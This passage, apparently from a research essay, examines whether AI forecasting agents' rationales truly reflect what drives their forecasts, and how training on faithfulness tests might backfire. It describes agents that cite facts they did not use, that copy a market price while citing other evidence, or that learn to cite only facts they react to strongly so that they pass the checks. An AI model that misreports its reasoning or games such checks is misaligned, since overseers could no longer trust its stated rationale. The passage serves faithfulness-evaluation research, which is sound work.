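The other cases are less clearly contradictions. The agent gave an 8% chance that the UN Security Council would adopt a ceasefire resolution, and a 10% chance that the US or Venezuelan government would confirm direct talks. Both events later happened by routes the agent had described. But a forecaster can describe how something could happen and still think it unlikely, and events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. An audit of the worst forecasts will find the cases where they did.

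In the fourth case, the agent gave an 85% chance that the Argentine peso would fall by at least 8%, and it fell by about 5%. The forecast matched the agent's analysis, but the analysis was one-sided, with seven paragraphs on the case for a large fall and one bullet point on the case against.

Changing a fact would not reliably expose the problem with the election forecast. Suppose the experimenter raises the primary turnout to 1.6 million, which brings the calculation to 1.95 million, and the forecast rises from 25% to 60%. The forecast moved the right way, but the original 25% still doesn't fit the rationale. A better check is to remove the probability from the original rationale and ask several people what probability the remaining text supports. If they answer about 60% rather than 25%, the agent either used a reason it did not state or failed to follow its own analysis.

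### What a failure shows

If the forecast stays near 67% after the experimenter negates the inflation report, the rationale looks false. But a truthful forecaster could give the same response:

| Explanation | Central-bank example | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| The rationale leaves out a fact | The bank has recently begun to react less to monthly inflation, so the report matters less than the experimenter assumed | Ask the forecaster for its likelihoods |
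| Other evidence carries the same news | A fall in fuel prices also points to low inflation | Remove both facts |
| The forecaster does not believe the edit | It remembers the bank's true inflation figure | Read the new rationale for doubts, then repeat the test with a fictional bank |

A rationale that leaves out a fact is incomplete, but what it does include may be true. Overlapping evidence is a particular problem for experiments that remove articles, because several articles often report the same event. In the 843 comparisons where the forecast shifted by 5 points or less, EF-8B may have relied on the removed article's news and found it again in another article.

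Most models readily accept invented evidence, so disbelief is the least likely explanation for them. If none of the three explanations accounts for the result, and the margin of error is small enough to rule out a meaningful shift, the experimenter has good evidence that the forecaster cited a fact it did not use. This does not show whether the forecast is accurate, since the forecaster may have copied a sound market price.

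### Training a model to pass

Developers could also use such tests to train models. *Position* (2026) proposes changing the factors that a model called decisive in its reasoning, then rewarding the model when its behaviour matches what that reasoning implied.

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) tests a related method on gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3 models. A second model reads the reasoning for one prompt and predicts the answer to a changed prompt. Training rewards reasoning that leads the second model to predict correctly. In one set of experiments, the prompts differed by a cue, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours one answer. Training raised the second model's score by 35 points on a measure that penalises both missing the cue's influence and predicting influence where there is none. For more general changes to the question,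 accuracy rose by only 2 points.

Hase and Potts stress that a trained model may still defer to the professor. The training makes the model's reasoning more informative about what it relies on, but doesn't make it rely on better evidence. A forecaster trained this way could still overreact to inflation, even if its reasoning showed more accurately how much inflation affected the forecast.

Rewarding the movement of the forecast carries a greater risk. Suppose every training edit calls for a large shift, and the forecaster learns to treat any inflation figure below expectations as if it were far below. When inflation is barely below expectations, the forecaster moves from 40% to 77% instead of 53%. The direction is right, but the 24-point error raises its expected Brier score by about 0.06 (0.24 squared). The forecaster could also learn to cite only facts that it responds to strongly, because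 the experimenter chooses which facts to edit from its rationale. Editing uncited facts as well would make this strategy less useful.

Developers can test the trained model on edits it has not seen, which works if the new edits differ enough from the old ones. Hase and Potts held six kinds of cue out of training and also tested cues that argued against an answer instead of for one. The improvement from training did not carry over to the opposing cues. A developer who trains a forecaster on reversals should therefore test it on weakened facts, irrelevant additions and unfamiliar subjects, not just on more reversals.

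Testing with a different measure also helps. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to score better on one faithfulness measure at a time. Among measures that alter the written reasoning, training on one improved another in 45 of 72 comparisons on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. Chance would produce about 36, so some of the improvement carried over to other measures, but a developer could not count on it.

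Developers can also score the trained model on real outcomes, which would penalise exaggerated movements. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) scores forecasting agents on three weekly sets from FutureX, a live benchmark, and on 229 resolved questions from ForecastBench. The ForecastBench scores exclude forecasts finished after the deadline, because an agent could have searched for the outcome.

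A test with 229 questions can still miss a harmful change to a forecaster. If the difference in Brier score between two versions of the forecaster varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.15, the average difference has a standard error of 0.01. An overreaction that worsened the score by 0.06 on every question would be obvious, but if it affected only one question in ten, it would worsen the average by 0.006, which is too small to distinguish from noise.

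Scoring on outcomes also does nothing to keep the rationale truthful, and may make it less truthful. Han and colleagues compared two 7-billion-parameter models before and after a kind of reinforcement learning that mainly rewards correct final answers. The pass rate on their test fell from 60% to 46% for MiMo and from 61% to 51% for Olmo 3. Two model families are limited evidence, but under outcome scoring a forecaster that copies the market price and cites the inflation report gets the same reward as one that admits to copying the price.
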